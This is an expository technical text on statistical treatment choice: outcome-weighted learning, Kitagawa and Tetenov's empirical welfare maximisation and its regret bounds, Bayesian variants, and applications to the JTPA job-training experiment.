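Yingqi Zhao, Donglin Zeng and colleagues built outcome-weighted learning on it in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning* (2012). The labels are the treatments received and the weights are outcomes divided by treatment probabilities, which must not be negative. To see why the hinge loss leads to the right answer, take people with characteristics $x$, whose average outcomes are $a$ with treatment and $b$ without. Their expected loss is

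$$
a \max(0, 1-f) + b \max(0, 1+f) = a + b - (a-b) f \quad \text{for } -1 \le f \le 1 .
$$

The loss is lowest at $f = 1$ if $a > b$ and at $f = -1$ if $a < b$. With unlimited data and no restriction on $f$, the method therefore finds the first best. Zhao and colleagues also proved convergence rates, but these slow as the number of covariates grows, as they do for flexible regression.

Without a restriction, the analyst can choose $f$ for each group separately. Kitagawa and Tetenov write that the approach cannot select from a constrained set of policies or respect a limit on the number of places. For example, suppose three equally common groups of applicants have past earnings of 1, 2 and 10 thousand dollars, and the agency knows that training changes their later earnings by exactly +3, −4 and +2 thousand. By law, the agency can restrict training only by setting a ceiling on past earnings.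 Training the first group alone gains 3 thousand dollars for every three applicants, while training everybody gains 1 thousand, so the ceiling should be between 1 and 2 thousand.

The analyst looks for a score $f(x) = \alpha - \beta x$, with $\beta \ge 0$ so that the rule is always a ceiling, and minimises the hinge loss weighted by the sizes of the effects. To give the first group a score of $+1$ and the second $-1$, the line must fall by 2 per thousand dollars, which gives the third group a score of $-17$. That group's label is "train", so it adds $2 \times 18 = 36$ to the loss. A constant score of $+1$ is wrong only for the second group and has a loss of $4 \times 2 = 8$, and no permitted line has a smaller loss. The hinge loss grows with a score's distance on the wrong side, although welfare depends only on which side the score is on. The resulting rule therefore trains everybody and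 loses two thirds of the attainable gain. More data cannot help, because the example has no sampling error.

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021), by Toru Kitagawa, Shosei Sakaguchi and Tetenov, shows when this happens. If the restrictions limit only which sets of people a policy may treat and leave the score otherwise free, minimising the hinge loss still leads to the best permitted policy. No other surrogate loss does so in general. The reason lies in how much each loss rises when a group's score is on the wrong side of zero. The smallest such rise is the difference between the loss at zero and the loss at the best score. For a group with average outcomes $a$ and $b$, the hinge loss is $a + b$ at zero and $2\min(a,b)$ at the best score. The difference is $|a - b|$, exactly the welfare at stake. For the squared loss, $(1 - Zf)^2$, the difference is $(a-b)^2/(a+b)$. Suppose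 treatment raises the earnings of one group from 4 to 6 and of an equally large group from 0 to 1, and the permitted policies can get only one of them right. The hinge loss rises by 2 for a mistake on the first group and by 1 for a mistake on the second, so minimising it leads to treating the first group. The squared loss rises by 0.4 and 1, so minimising it leads to treating the second group, which gains less.

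Restricting the form of the score is more dangerous, because even the hinge loss can then fail, as it did with the straight line. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov give conditions on the class of scores under which the hinge loss is safe. For an earnings ceiling, one safe choice is to allow any score that never rises with past earnings, instead of only straight lines. In the example, the best such score is $+1$ for the first group and $-1$ for the other two, with a hinge loss of $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the agency trains the right people. An agency that has to publish a points formula, with fixed points for each year of schooling and each thousand dollars earned, cannot use this wider class. It would have to search among the formulas for the one with the highest estimated welfare.

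## The EWM rule and its regret bounds, 2015 to 2018

An agency uses EWM when it searches its points formulas for the one with the highest estimated welfare. Kitagawa and Tetenov proved an upper limit on EWM's regret that holds in every population meeting four conditions. They also proved that no procedure's worst-case regret shrinks faster than EWM's as the sample grows. Both results assume that the agency knows the propensity score, as it does when a lottery decided who got treatment.

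### The four assumptions

Under unconfoundedness, the calculation behind the IPW identity gives $E[W_n(G)] = W(G)$ for every policy $G$, so each welfare estimate differs from the true welfare only through sampling error.

Bounded outcomes and overlap limit how far one person can move an estimate. Every outcome lies between $-M/2$ and $M/2$, and every propensity score between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$. Person $i$, with record $Z_i = (Y_i, D_i, X_i)$, contributes $f_G(Z_i)$ to the average $W_n(G)$. This contribution is the outcome divided by the probability of the treatment received if that treatment matches the policy, and zero otherwise. The outcome is at most $M/2$ in size and the divisor is at least $\kappa$, so the contribution is at most $M/(2\kappa)$ in size. In the JTPA study $\kappa = 1/3$, so the limit is $1.5M$. Kitagawa and Tetenov call the bound on outcomes innocuous because the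 agency can compute the policy without knowing $M$. But $M$ has to cover every outcome, so a few people with very high earnings make it large and the guarantee weak.

The last condition is that the policy class has a finite VC dimension $v$, which limits how closely a policy can fit the noise in the sample.

### Regret is at most twice the largest estimation error

Let $G^*$ be the best policy in the class and $\hat G$ the one that EWM selects. Adding and subtracting their estimated welfare gives

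$$
W(G^*) - W(\hat G) = \underbrace{W(G^*) - W_n(G^*)}_{\text{error for } G^*} + \underbrace{W_n(G^*) - W_n(\hat G)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{W_n(\hat G) - W(\hat G)}_{\text{error for } \hat G} .
$$

The middle term cannot be positive, because $\hat G$ has the highest estimate in the class. Each of the other two is at most the largest estimation error, so

$$
W(G^*) - W(\hat G) \;\le\; 2 \sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \big|W_n(G) - W(G)\big| .
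$$

For instance, if the estimate for every earnings ceiling is within 0.3 of the truth, the agency loses at most 0.6 by choosing the ceiling with the highest estimate.

It remains to find out how large the largest error is on average. For one policy fixed in advance this is easy. The estimate is an average of $n$ independent contributions of size at most $M/(2\kappa)$, so its expected error is at most $M/(2\kappa\sqrt n)$. With more policies, chance has more opportunities to produce a large error. Hoeffding's inequality gives, for a list of $N$ policies,

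$$
E \max_{G} \big|W_n(G) - W(G)\big| \;\le\; \frac{M}{2\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N)}{n}} .
$$

The bound grows slowly with the length of the list, and is about four times as large for a thousand policies as for one. But a class of points formulas contains infinitely many policies, so this inequality gives no bound for it.

### Symmetrisation

The way around this is to replace the unknown population with random signs. Imagine a second sample of $n$ people from the same population, and let $W_n'(G)$ be the estimate from it. The true welfare $W(G)$ is the average of $W_n'(G)$ over all such samples, and the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maximum. It follows that

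$$
E \sup_G \big|W_n(G) - W(G)\big| \;\le\; E \sup_G \big|W_n(G) - W_n'(G)\big| .
$$

Now pair person $i$ of the real sample with person $i$ of the imaginary one. Both come from the same population, so swapping them changes none of the probabilities. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, which multiplies the pair's difference by a random sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$. Splitting the result into its two halves, one for each sample, gives

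$$
E \sup_G \big|W_n(G) - W(G)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{n}\, E \sup_G \Big| \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f_G(Z_i) \Big| .
$$

We can now hold the data fixed, since the coin tosses supply all the randomness we need. Two policies that treat the same people in the sample have the same sum, so even for an infinite class we only need to count the patterns of treatment it can produce among $n$ people. Earnings ceilings produce at most $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible patterns, and a class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most $(n+1)^v$. Using $(n+1)^v$ as the number of policies in the formula for a finite list bounds the error by a multiple of $\sqrt{v \ln n / n}$.

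### Removing the logarithm

This is the theorem's bound with an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$. The factor comes from counting each pattern as a separate chance for a large error, although many patterns differ in the treatment of only a few people and so have almost the same error. Kitagawa and Tetenov remove it with a standard technique called chaining.

Measure the distance between two policies by the root mean square difference between their contributions $f_G(Z_i)$ over the sample, and write $F = M/(2\kappa)$ for the largest possible contribution. Choose a short list of policies such that every policy in the class is within $F/2$ of one on the list. Choose a longer list that comes within $F/4$ of every policy, then one that comes within $F/8$, and so on. Any policy can now be reached by a chain of steps through these lists, and its sum of signed contributions is the sum of the steps.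 A step at level $k$ covers a distance of at most $3F/2^k$. If the list at that level has $N_k$ policies, there are at most $N_k^2$ possible steps, and the expected size of the largest is at most

$$
3\sqrt n\,\frac{F}{2^k}\sqrt{2 \ln(2N_k^2)} .
$$

Because the VC dimension $v$ is finite, a known result in probability theory bounds the list length $N_k$ by a constant times $(v+1)(16e)^{v+1}\,2^{2vk}$, so $\ln N_k$ grows at most in proportion to $vk$. Level $k$ therefore adds at most a constant multiple of $F\sqrt{nv}\cdot\sqrt{k}/2^k$. The sum over all levels is finite because $2^k$ grows much faster than $\sqrt k$, so the largest signed sum is on average at most $C' F\sqrt{nv}$ for some constant $C'$.

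VC dimension describes the policy class, but the sums also involve weighted outcomes. Kitagawa and Tetenov verify that the weights add no complexity, since each person's contribution can take only two values, depending on whether the policy treats that person.

Multiplying by the $2/n$ from symmetrisation and the 2 from the comparison of $\hat G$ with $G^*$ gives their upper bound, with $C = 2C'$:

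$$
W^*_{\mathcal G} - E\big[W(\hat G_{EWM})\big] \;\le\; C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} .
$$

It holds for every sample size and in every population that meets the four assumptions.

### Why the policy is easier to learn than the treatment effect

The proof does not require a good estimate of $\tau(x)$. Athey and Wager call this a key insight of the theorem, because $\tau$ is usually much harder to learn than a policy. Estimating the effect of training on applicants with particular characteristics requires data on people who resemble them, and there are fewer such people when there are more characteristics to match. According to Kitagawa and Tetenov's supplement, the error of a good regression estimate shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(2+d/\beta)}$, where $d$ is the number of covariates and $\beta$ measures how smooth the average outcomes are. With ten covariates and $\beta = 1$, the error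 shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many people. For a linear rule in the same ten covariates, $v$ is 11, and halving the regret bound takes four times as many people.

The welfare of a policy is an average over the whole population, so errors about particular people largely cancel. Each score $\Gamma_i$ from the classification argument is a very noisy estimate of the effect on people like person $i$, because it rests on one person's outcome, but the average of thousands of scores is accurate. This works only because the policy class is restricted. Stoye's no-data result applies when the benchmark is a first-best policy that may follow any pattern.

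### Why no procedure learns faster

Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound is for any procedure $\hat G$ that uses the data, whether or not the policies it selects belong to the class. For $n \ge 16v$,

$$
\sup_{P}\Big\{W^*_{\mathcal G} - E\big[W(\hat G)\big]\Big\} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 e^{-2\sqrt2}\, M\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} \;\approx\; 0.03\,M\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} ,
$$

where $P$ ranges over the populations that satisfy the assumptions. The proof constructs populations in which the best policy depends on $v$ coin tosses that the data barely reveal.

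Suppose the population consists of $v$ equally large groups, one at each of $v$ covariate values that the class shatters. In the experiment, a fair coin assigns treatment. Everyone's outcome without treatment is 0. With treatment it is either $M/2$ or $-M/2$, and the probability of $M/2$ is $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ in some groups and $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ in the rest. The average effect of treatment in each group is therefore $+\gamma M$ or $-\gamma M$, and a hidden coin toss for each group decides the sign. The best policy overall treats exactly the groups with a positive effect. The class contains this policy because it shatters the $v$ values, so a procedure gains nothing by looking outside the class. Regret equals $\gamma M$ times the expected share of groups that the procedure gets wrong.

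As in the example behind the no-data result, the tosses are independent, so a procedure has to judge each group on its own data. Within a group, all that matters is which of the two outcomes is more common among treated people, and by how many people it leads. Call this lead $L$. The best available guess is that the effect is positive if good outcomes lead and negative if bad ones do. The probability that the guess is wrong is

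$$
\frac{1}{1 + a^{L}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, a^{-L}, \qquad a = \frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma} .
$$

Because $a^{-L}$ is convex in $L$, its average is at least $a^{-E[L]}$. Regret averaged over the hidden tosses is therefore at least $\tfrac12 \gamma M\, a^{-E[L]}$, and regret in the worst population is at least as large as this average.

The last step is to choose $\gamma$. As with Manski's sampling term, regret is greatest when the effect is about as large as the noise, so $\gamma$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{v/n}$. Let $\gamma = 0.3\sqrt{v/n}$. A group has $n/(2v)$ treated people on average, the expected lead is at most $1.1\sqrt{n/(2v)}$, and $\ln a$ is about $4\gamma$. The factor $a^{-E[L]}$ is then at least 0.38, so the worst-case regret exceeds $0.05\,M\sqrt{v/n}$.

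This is more than the theorem requires. Kitagawa and Tetenov's proof, in the supplement to their 2017 working paper, omits a factor of 2 when bounding the lead, and their choice of $\gamma = \sqrt{v/n}$ does not give the constant they state. The smaller $\gamma$ does give that constant, so the theorem still holds.

Kitagawa and Tetenov's 2017 working paper uses records on 11,204 adults from the JTPA study. For straight-line rules in education and past earnings, $v = 3$, so $\sqrt{v/n} = 0.0164$ and the lower bound is $0.00048M$. If 30-month earnings had a range of 100,000 dollars, every procedure would lose at least 48 dollars per applicant in some population. Halving this bound would take four times as many people, or 44,816.

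Each of the three groups has about 3,735 people, half of them treated, and a hidden toss sets the group's treatment effect at plus or minus 0.49% of $M$. Each treated person therefore has a 50.5% or 49.5% chance of a good outcome. An agency that follows the majority of the roughly 1,870 treated outcomes in a group makes the wrong choice about a third of the time, and loses $0.0016M$ on average. That is more than three times the theorem's figure, so even the lower bound is loose.

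The lower bound also applies to classes of infinite VC dimension. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, give the example of a scholarship whose minimum grade must rise with parental income but may rise in any pattern. Such a class shatters sets of any size, so for each $n$ one can construct a population in which coin tosses decide the sign of the treatment effect at $n/16$ covariate values. The lower bound therefore stays at about $0.007M$ however large the sample. They conclude that, if covariates are continuous, no procedure has a guaranteed rate for such a class without further assumptions about the population.

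### What rate-optimality leaves open

Both bounds are proportional to $\sqrt{v/n}$, so EWM is minimax rate-optimal. Opocher distinguishes this from minimax optimality, which means that no procedure has a lower worst-case regret. A procedure with ten times the regret of EWM in every population would also be rate-optimal.

The upper bound is much larger than the lower bound. Its constant $C$ depends on another constant whose value is not given in the probability literature. If that constant were 1, $C$ would be about 78, and the upper bound for the JTPA sample with $v = 3$ would be $3.8M$, nearly 8,000 times the lower bound. No policy can lose more than $M$, because no average effect exceeds $M$, so the upper bound would rule nothing out. The sample would need about 160,000 people for the upper bound to fall below $M$.

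The case where the agency can only train everybody or nobody, so that $v = 1$, suggests that the truth is much closer to the lower bound. The sign rule then has a worst-case regret of about 0.17 standard errors, which at this sample size is at most $0.0017M$. The lower bound is $0.0003M$ and the upper bound is $2.2M$. An agency planning a trial should therefore not compute its sample size from the upper bound. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) has regret bounds with explicit constants and credits Athey and Wager with others, but such bounds take more delicate proofs. Athey and Wager's bounds also hold only as the sample becomes large, while Kitagawa and Tetenov's hold at any size.

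The overlap constant $\kappa$ appears only in the upper bound, so the theorems do not show how fast regret grows when some treatments are rarely tried. The lower bound lacks $\kappa$ because a fair coin assigns treatment in the hard populations used to prove it. If each person were treated with probability $\kappa$, a group would have only $\kappa n / v$ treated people on average, and the same argument would give a lower bound proportional to $M\sqrt{v/(\kappa n)}$. Worst-case regret therefore grows at least as fast as $1/\sqrt\kappa$ as overlap weakens, and in large samples it grows no faster. The large-sample result follows from a sharper inequality in Kitagawa and Tetenov's supplement, which they use to prove faster rates when few people have effects close to zero. The inequality depends on the typical size of the contributions, at most $M/(2\sqrt\kappa)$, instead of the largest possible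 size, $M/(2\kappa)$. Applied to the upper bound, it replaces $1/\kappa$ with $1/\sqrt\kappa$ once $n$ is a large multiple of $v/\kappa$.

The guarantee bounds the average loss over samples. No policy in the class can beat the best one, so the loss is never negative, and at most one sample in ten can produce a policy that loses more than ten times the average. But an agency cannot tell whether its own sample is one of these. A bound on the loss from the policy it chose would have to use the observed data, and this bound depends only on $M$, $\kappa$, $v$ and $n$.

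### Classes that grow, and how outcomes are coded

The upper bound holds at every sample size, so the policy class can change with the sample. For example, an agency might add characteristics to its points formula as records accumulate. If $v$ grows in proportion to $n^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, regret falls at least as fast as $n^{-(1-\lambda)/2}$. With $v = \sqrt n$, a sample of 10,000 people gives a VC dimension of 100, and $\sqrt{v/n}$ is 0.1. Halving that to 0.05 takes 160,000 people, sixteen times as many. The lower bound grows with $v$ in the same way, so EWM remains rate-optimal. The benchmark for regret can also change, because a larger class may contain a better policy.

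A practical weakness of EWM is that its choice can depend on how the analyst codes the outcome, so an analyst could pick the coding that produces a preferred result. Multiplying all outcomes by a positive number does not affect the choice, but adding a number to all of them can. Suppose four applicants fall in one earnings band, three are randomly assigned to training, and all four later earn 10 thousand dollars. Training evidently made no difference. With a propensity score of 1/2, however, the scores in the band sum to $2 \times (30 - 10) = 40$, so EWM estimates a gain from training the band. If the analyst records earnings relative to a target of 20 thousand, every outcome is $-10$ and the sum is $-40$, which counts against training.

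The imbalance fades in large samples. For small ones, Kitagawa and Tetenov propose subtracting the sample mean from every outcome before applying EWM. In the example every outcome becomes zero, and so does the band's score. This demeaned version gives the same policy whatever constant the analyst adds. They prove that its regret is at most

$$
C M\Big(\frac{2}{\kappa}+1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} .
$$

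For the same $M$, the demeaned rule's bound is more than twice as large as the original, but the demeaned rule can use a smaller $M$. The original needs a range centred on zero, so earnings between 0 and 100,000 dollars require $M = 200{,}000$. Subtracting the mean removes that requirement, so $M$ can be 100,000. With $\kappa = 1/3$, the bounds are then nearly equal, at $600{,}000\,C\sqrt{v/n}$ for the original and $700{,}000\,C\sqrt{v/n}$ for the demeaned rule. The evidence that demeaning helps comes from simulations, in which Kitagawa and Tetenov report that the demeaned rule was never much worse than the original and did much better when the average outcome was far from zero.

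### Is EWM Bayes-optimal for some prior?

At the end of their paper, Kitagawa and Tetenov left open whether EWM has the lowest worst-case regret among rate-optimal procedures in large samples, and whether it is admissible, meaning that no other procedure does at least as well in every population and better in some. They also asked whether EWM is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agency starts with a probability distribution over possible populations (the prior), updates it with the data to get a posterior, and chooses the policy with the highest expected welfare under the posterior. If EWM were Bayes-optimal for some prior, that prior would show which beliefs about the population could lead an agency to use it.

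Updating normally requires a likelihood, a model of how the population generates outcomes. Kitagawa, Lopez and Rowley point out in *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022) that a wrong model can lead to a poor policy even in large samples. They avoid the model by putting the probability distribution on the policies themselves and updating it with estimated welfare. The resulting assignment is random, whereas a Bayesian who cares about average outcomes has no need to randomise.

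The closest thing to an answer came from Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*. The welfare of every policy depends only on the joint distribution of the covariates and the two weighted outcomes, $YD/e(X)$ and $Y(1-D)/(1-e(X))$. Ye puts the prior directly on this distribution, in the form of a Dirichlet process. To specify one, the agency supplies a guess at the distribution, $P_0$, and a positive number $m$, the prior mass, which says how many records the guess is worth. After $n$ records, the expected welfare of a policy is a weighted average of its welfare under the guess and its estimate from the data:

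$$
\frac{m}{m+n}\,W_{P_0}(G) + \frac{n}{m+n}\,W_n(G) .
$$

Ye calls the policy that maximises this average the posterior expected welfare maximiser. As $m$ shrinks to zero, the average reduces to $W_n(G)$ and the policy becomes the EWM policy.

In the example with eight applicants, a strong enough prior changes the chosen ceiling. In the data, the estimated gains from ceilings $t = 1$ to $4$ are 1.50, 2.00, 1.00 and 1.25. Suppose the agency guesses that training raises earnings by 2 thousand dollars in every band, which implies gains of 0.50, 1.00, 1.50 and 2.00. If the guess counts as four records (a prior mass of four), it gets a weight of one third, and $t = 2$ still has the highest combined gain, at 1.67 against 1.50 for training everybody. If it counts as eight, the weights are equal and training everybody is best, at 1.63 against 1.50 for $t = 2$. The choice changes at a prior mass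 of six.

Ye proves that regret still falls at the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$ for any fixed prior mass. The proof repeats the upper-bound argument with the weighted average in place of $W_n$. The prior adds an error of at most a constant times $m/(m+n)$, which shrinks like $1/n$ and soon becomes negligible beside the sampling error. A badly wrong guess can make the constant much larger but does not slow the rate.

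EWM is only a limit of Bayes-optimal policies, because a Dirichlet process with zero mass is not a prior, and Ye does not identify a prior for which EWM is optimal. Ye also models beliefs about weighted outcomes rather than the potential outcomes themselves, because a known propensity score has no natural place in the usual Bayesian model and because regret guarantees are harder to prove for priors on potential outcomes. Under this approach, with no prior mass, a posterior draw gives each record a random weight. In most draws the weighted share of treated people therefore differs from the two thirds that the JTPA lottery fixed by design, even though a fully Bayesian agency would rule out such populations.

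Ye also uses the posterior to describe uncertainty about the best achievable welfare. With the JTPA data and no treatment costs, EWM's estimate lies at the 31st percentile of the posterior for the linear class and at the 23rd for decision trees of depth two. Ye takes this as a sign that EWM may understate the best achievable welfare. That inference seems doubtful, because the records are reweighted and the best policy is chosen again for each draw, and an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. The posterior mean would therefore lie above EWM's estimate almost by construction, even in a population where training does nothing and EWM's estimate is already too high.

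## EWM against regression-based rules on data, from 2018

EWM's regret bounds apply to the worst-case population, so they don't show how well the method performs in the one population an agency faces. Kitagawa and Tetenov compared it with two regression-based rules on data from the JTPA experiment. Athey and Wager used data from California's GAIN programme, where the treatment probabilities have to be estimated, but most later comparisons have reused the JTPA data.

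### The job-training application

The 2017 working paper uses the 11,204 adult records, and its policies depend only on education and past earnings. "Treatment" means access to the services, whether or not the applicant used them, because an agency can decide who is eligible but cannot make anyone attend. The outcome is total earnings in the 30 months after assignment. A second version subtracts the $774 cost, which gives a dollar of public spending the same weight as a dollar of earnings.

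Kitagawa and Tetenov applied EWM to linear rules and quadrant rules. A quadrant rule sets one threshold for education and one for past earnings, and treats people on the chosen side of both. One plug-in rule uses predictions from linear regressions and the other uses predictions from kernel regressions, which predict a person's outcome by averaging over people with similar characteristics. The table gives estimated gains over treating nobody, in dollars per person in the population, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

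| Rule | Share treated, no cost | Gain, no cost | Share treated, $774 cost | Gain, $774 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | 1,157 (513 to 1,801) | 100% | 385 (−259 to 1,028) |
| EWM, quadrant | 93% | 1,277 (519 to 2,034) | 83% | 687 (−71 to 1,445) |
| EWM, linear | 90% | 1,408 (592 to 2,225) | 90% | 712 (−107 to 1,532) |
| Linear-regression plug-in | 100% | 1,157 | 96% | 466 |
| Kernel plug-in | 82% | 1,867 | 69% | 1,257 |

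When the cost of treatment is included, the intervals for both EWM policies include zero, so either policy could cost more than it brings in. To account for the search over policies, Kitagawa and Tetenov resampled the records many times and recorded the largest change in any policy's estimated gain from its original value. The distribution of these largest changes sets the width of the intervals. Without the cost, the intervals extend about $640 on either side of the estimate for treating everyone and $820 for the linear class, which has more policies whose estimates can change by chance. They gave no intervals for the plug-in rules.

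The ranking in the table is less informative than it looks. Both EWM classes include the policy of treating everyone, and the linear class also includes the linear-regression rule. The linear EWM rule therefore had to score at least as high as those two policies in the same sample, even if training had the same effect on everybody.

The people whom EWM leaves out may not actually do worse with training. The linear rule gains $251 more than treating everyone by excluding a tenth of the population, so the excluded people must have an average estimated effect of about −$2,500 each. The standard error of the average effect is $329 for the whole sample, so it would be about $1,040 for a tenth of the sample, which puts the estimate 2.4 standard errors below zero. That would be fairly strong evidence if somebody had named the group in advance, but the search picked it out of a very large number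 of candidates because its estimate was so low.

The kernel rule has by far the highest estimated gain, but that estimate comes from the same data used to choose the rule. Each person's earnings help decide whether the rule treats people like them, and then count towards its estimated gain. The estimates also imply that the 18% of people the rule leaves out would lose about $3,900 each from training, which is hard to believe when people were free to decline the services. Kitagawa and Tetenov object instead that the rule's pattern of treated and untreated people is patchy and that an agency could not easily write it into a regulation.

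The linear regression and the linear EWM rule also differ on past earnings. The regression estimates that training has a larger effect on people who earned more, whereas the EWM rule favours people who earned less. The two rules converge as the sample grows if the regression is correctly specified, so the difference may be a sign that the regression is misspecified. It may also be noise, since either method could produce either sign if the effect hardly varies with past earnings.

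### Later analyses of the same experiment

Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, tested plug-in rules more strictly. They used 9,223 people, which they describe as the sample in the 2018 journal version. Kitagawa and Rowley (2024), in *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning*, use the same number and explain that these are the adults with data on both education and past earnings. With this smaller sample, the lower bound on regret for linear rules rises by about a tenth. The estimated gain from treating everyone, before subtracting the cost, is $1,290 instead of $1,157. This $133 difference is larger than the quadrant rule's whole advantage over treating everyone.

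Ponomarev and Semenova fitted a random forest, a flexible regression that averages many decision trees, to education and past earnings. They then estimated the gain from the resulting plug-in rule on people whose data weren't used to fit it. The rule treats 77% of people and gains $996, which is $293 less than treating everyone. Two plug-in rules based on past earnings alone gained $246 and $220 less than treating everyone. The standard errors are between $335 and $395, so these shortfalls don't prove that targeting does harm. They do suggest that most of the kernel rule's $710 advantage came from testing it on the data used to fit it. The random-forest rule still does worse after subtracting the cost of treatment, with a net gain of about $400 against $516 for treating everyone. A rule designed with the cost in mind might do better.

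They found education somewhat more promising, but only at the highest levels. The effect of training was not statistically significant in eleven of the twelve education groups. Among policies that train everyone at or below a given level of education, the best one leaves out only college graduates, about 4% of the sample, and has an estimated gain of $1,440.

They also calculated a 95% lower confidence bound on what the best policy can achieve. Treating everyone gives a bound of $718. The bound rises to $783 when two further cutoffs are allowed, at the points where people leave high school or college without graduating. With all twelve cutoffs it is $650 or $724, depending on the method, because every extra policy adds a chance of error. An analyst with a good reason to consider only a few cutoffs can therefore report a higher bound than one who considers all twelve.

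Other analysts settled the direction of targeting by assumption. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan allowed only rules whose earnings ceiling does not rise with education, arguing that voters might not accept a training programme reserved for the well educated and well paid. This excludes the direction that the linear regression recommended. They got quite different policies from EWM with a straight boundary and with a separate ceiling for each level of education. Their own method, which penalises complicated classes, chose a boundary with a single kink. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) also adopts a separate ceiling for each level of education. In *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), the policy maker sorts people into nine brackets of education and income and decides on each bracket separately, with no restriction on the direction of targeting.

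Ye compared linear rules with decision trees, using the Bayesian method described earlier. On the JTPA data and data from an experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets, the posterior strongly favoured trees as the class with the higher attainable welfare. The method picks the best tree again for each draw, so it favours a class that is good at fitting noise. A comparison on held-out data would be more convincing. In a simulation calibrated to the bed-net data, Ye's method and EWM had similar regret.

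Two other papers use the same experiment to study different questions. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) gives confidence bands for both the best policy and its value, with and without the $774 cost. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) uses data on 9,872 adults, with actual enrolment as the treatment and the logarithm of earnings as the outcome. It finds that a planner who dislikes risk would choose essentially the same policy as one who does not.

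### When a regression stays wrong, and when it learns faster

The case for maximising welfare directly depends on what happens when a regression is misspecified. In the earlier example, three equally common groups have past earnings of $1,000, $2,000 and $10,000, and training changes their later earnings by +$3,000, −$4,000 and +$2,000 respectively. Suppose the agency can train either everyone above or everyone below a cutoff on past earnings. The best policy still trains only the first group, for a total gain of $3,000 for every three applicants.

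With unlimited data, a linear regression on past earnings $x$ estimates the effect as

$$
\hat\tau(x) = -0.62 + 0.22\,x ,
$$

which is −0.40, −0.18 and +1.58 for the three groups. The plug-in rule therefore trains only the third group and gains 2 thousand dollars, a third less than the best policy, and more data will not change it. The third group is so far from the other two that it tilts the line upwards. As with the JTPA data, the regression favours people with high past earnings and EWM favours those with low ones. *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on finding groups of people who benefit from a treatment, gives this failure as the reason to maximise estimated welfare directly when the regression model may be wrong.

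A flexible regression does not have this problem. Kitagawa and Tetenov concede that if the first-best rule lies outside the class, a flexible plug-in rule will outperform EWM once the sample is large enough, though with many characteristics the sample may have to be enormous.

A regression of the right form has a stronger case because its welfare loss shrinks faster as the sample grows. Suppose the effect depends on one characteristic, passes through zero once and changes steadily around that point. If the agency sets its cutoff a small distance $\delta$ from the right place, the share of people it treats wrongly and the size of the effect for those people are both proportional to $\delta$, so the welfare loss is proportional to $\delta^2$. A correct regression locates the crossing point with an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so its loss shrinks like $1/n$.

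EWM locates the cutoff by comparing estimated welfare. Two cutoffs a distance $\delta$ apart differ only in how they treat the people in between, and the noise in that comparison is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta/n}$. EWM cannot reliably tell the cutoffs apart until the true difference exceeds the noise:

$$
\delta^2 > \sqrt{\delta/n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta > n^{-1/3} .
$$

Its loss therefore shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. With eight times as many people, the regression's loss falls to an eighth and EWM's to a quarter.

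This advantage comes entirely from the regression's assumption about the shape of the effect. Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that when few people have effects near zero, and the effect may otherwise vary in any way that keeps the first best in the class, no procedure can guarantee a faster rate than $n^{-2/3}$. They also warn against ranking EWM and flexible plug-in rules by their rates, since the two guarantees cover different sets of populations. They recommend choosing according to what the analyst can credibly assume. An analyst who trusts a curve for the effect has reason to use the regression, but EWM is safer for one who knows only which policies are allowed.

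An analyst can also combine the two approaches by estimating outcomes with a regression and then searching a restricted class for the policy with the best predicted result. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) does this for linear rules and shallow decision trees. The method produces a policy that an agency can use, but errors in the regression still affect the choice of policy.

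### Finding the best policy in the class

A linear regression has a formula, whereas EWM needs a search. For linear rules the problem is to choose weights $\beta$ that maximise the sum of $g_i$ over everyone with $X_i^\top\beta \ge 0$. Here $g_i$ is person $i$'s score divided by $n$, and $X_i$ includes a constant. The sum changes in jumps, so methods that follow a slope uphill do not work. Kitagawa and Tetenov rewrote the problem with a variable $z_i$ for each person, equal to one for those the rule treats and zero for the others:

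$$
\max_{\beta,\,z}\; \sum_{i=1}^n g_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{X_i^\top\beta}{C_i} < z_i \le 1 + \frac{X_i^\top\beta}{C_i}, \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\} .
$$

The constant $C_i$ exceeds the largest possible value of $|X_i^\top\beta|$, so the fraction lies between −1 and 1. If the fraction is zero or positive, the left-hand inequality forces $z_i = 1$. If it is negative, the right-hand one forces $z_i = 0$. Everything else is linear, so this is a mixed-integer linear programme, which commercial software can solve exactly by ruling out large batches of solutions at once instead of trying each one. An older formulation used only one of the two inequalities for each person. Including both made the computation 10 to 40 times faster in Kitagawa and Tetenov's applications.

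A quadrant rule needs two such variables per person, $z^1_i$ and $z^2_i$, and a third, $z^*_i$, that records whether the person passes both tests:

$$
z^1_i + z^2_i - 1 \;\le\; z^*_i \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(z^1_i + z^2_i\big) .
$$

A limit on places takes more computation. The lottery among eligible people makes the objective nonlinear, so Kitagawa and Tetenov solve a separate optimisation problem for each possible number of eligible people. With 9,223 applicants and places for a quarter of them, that means almost 7,000 problems.

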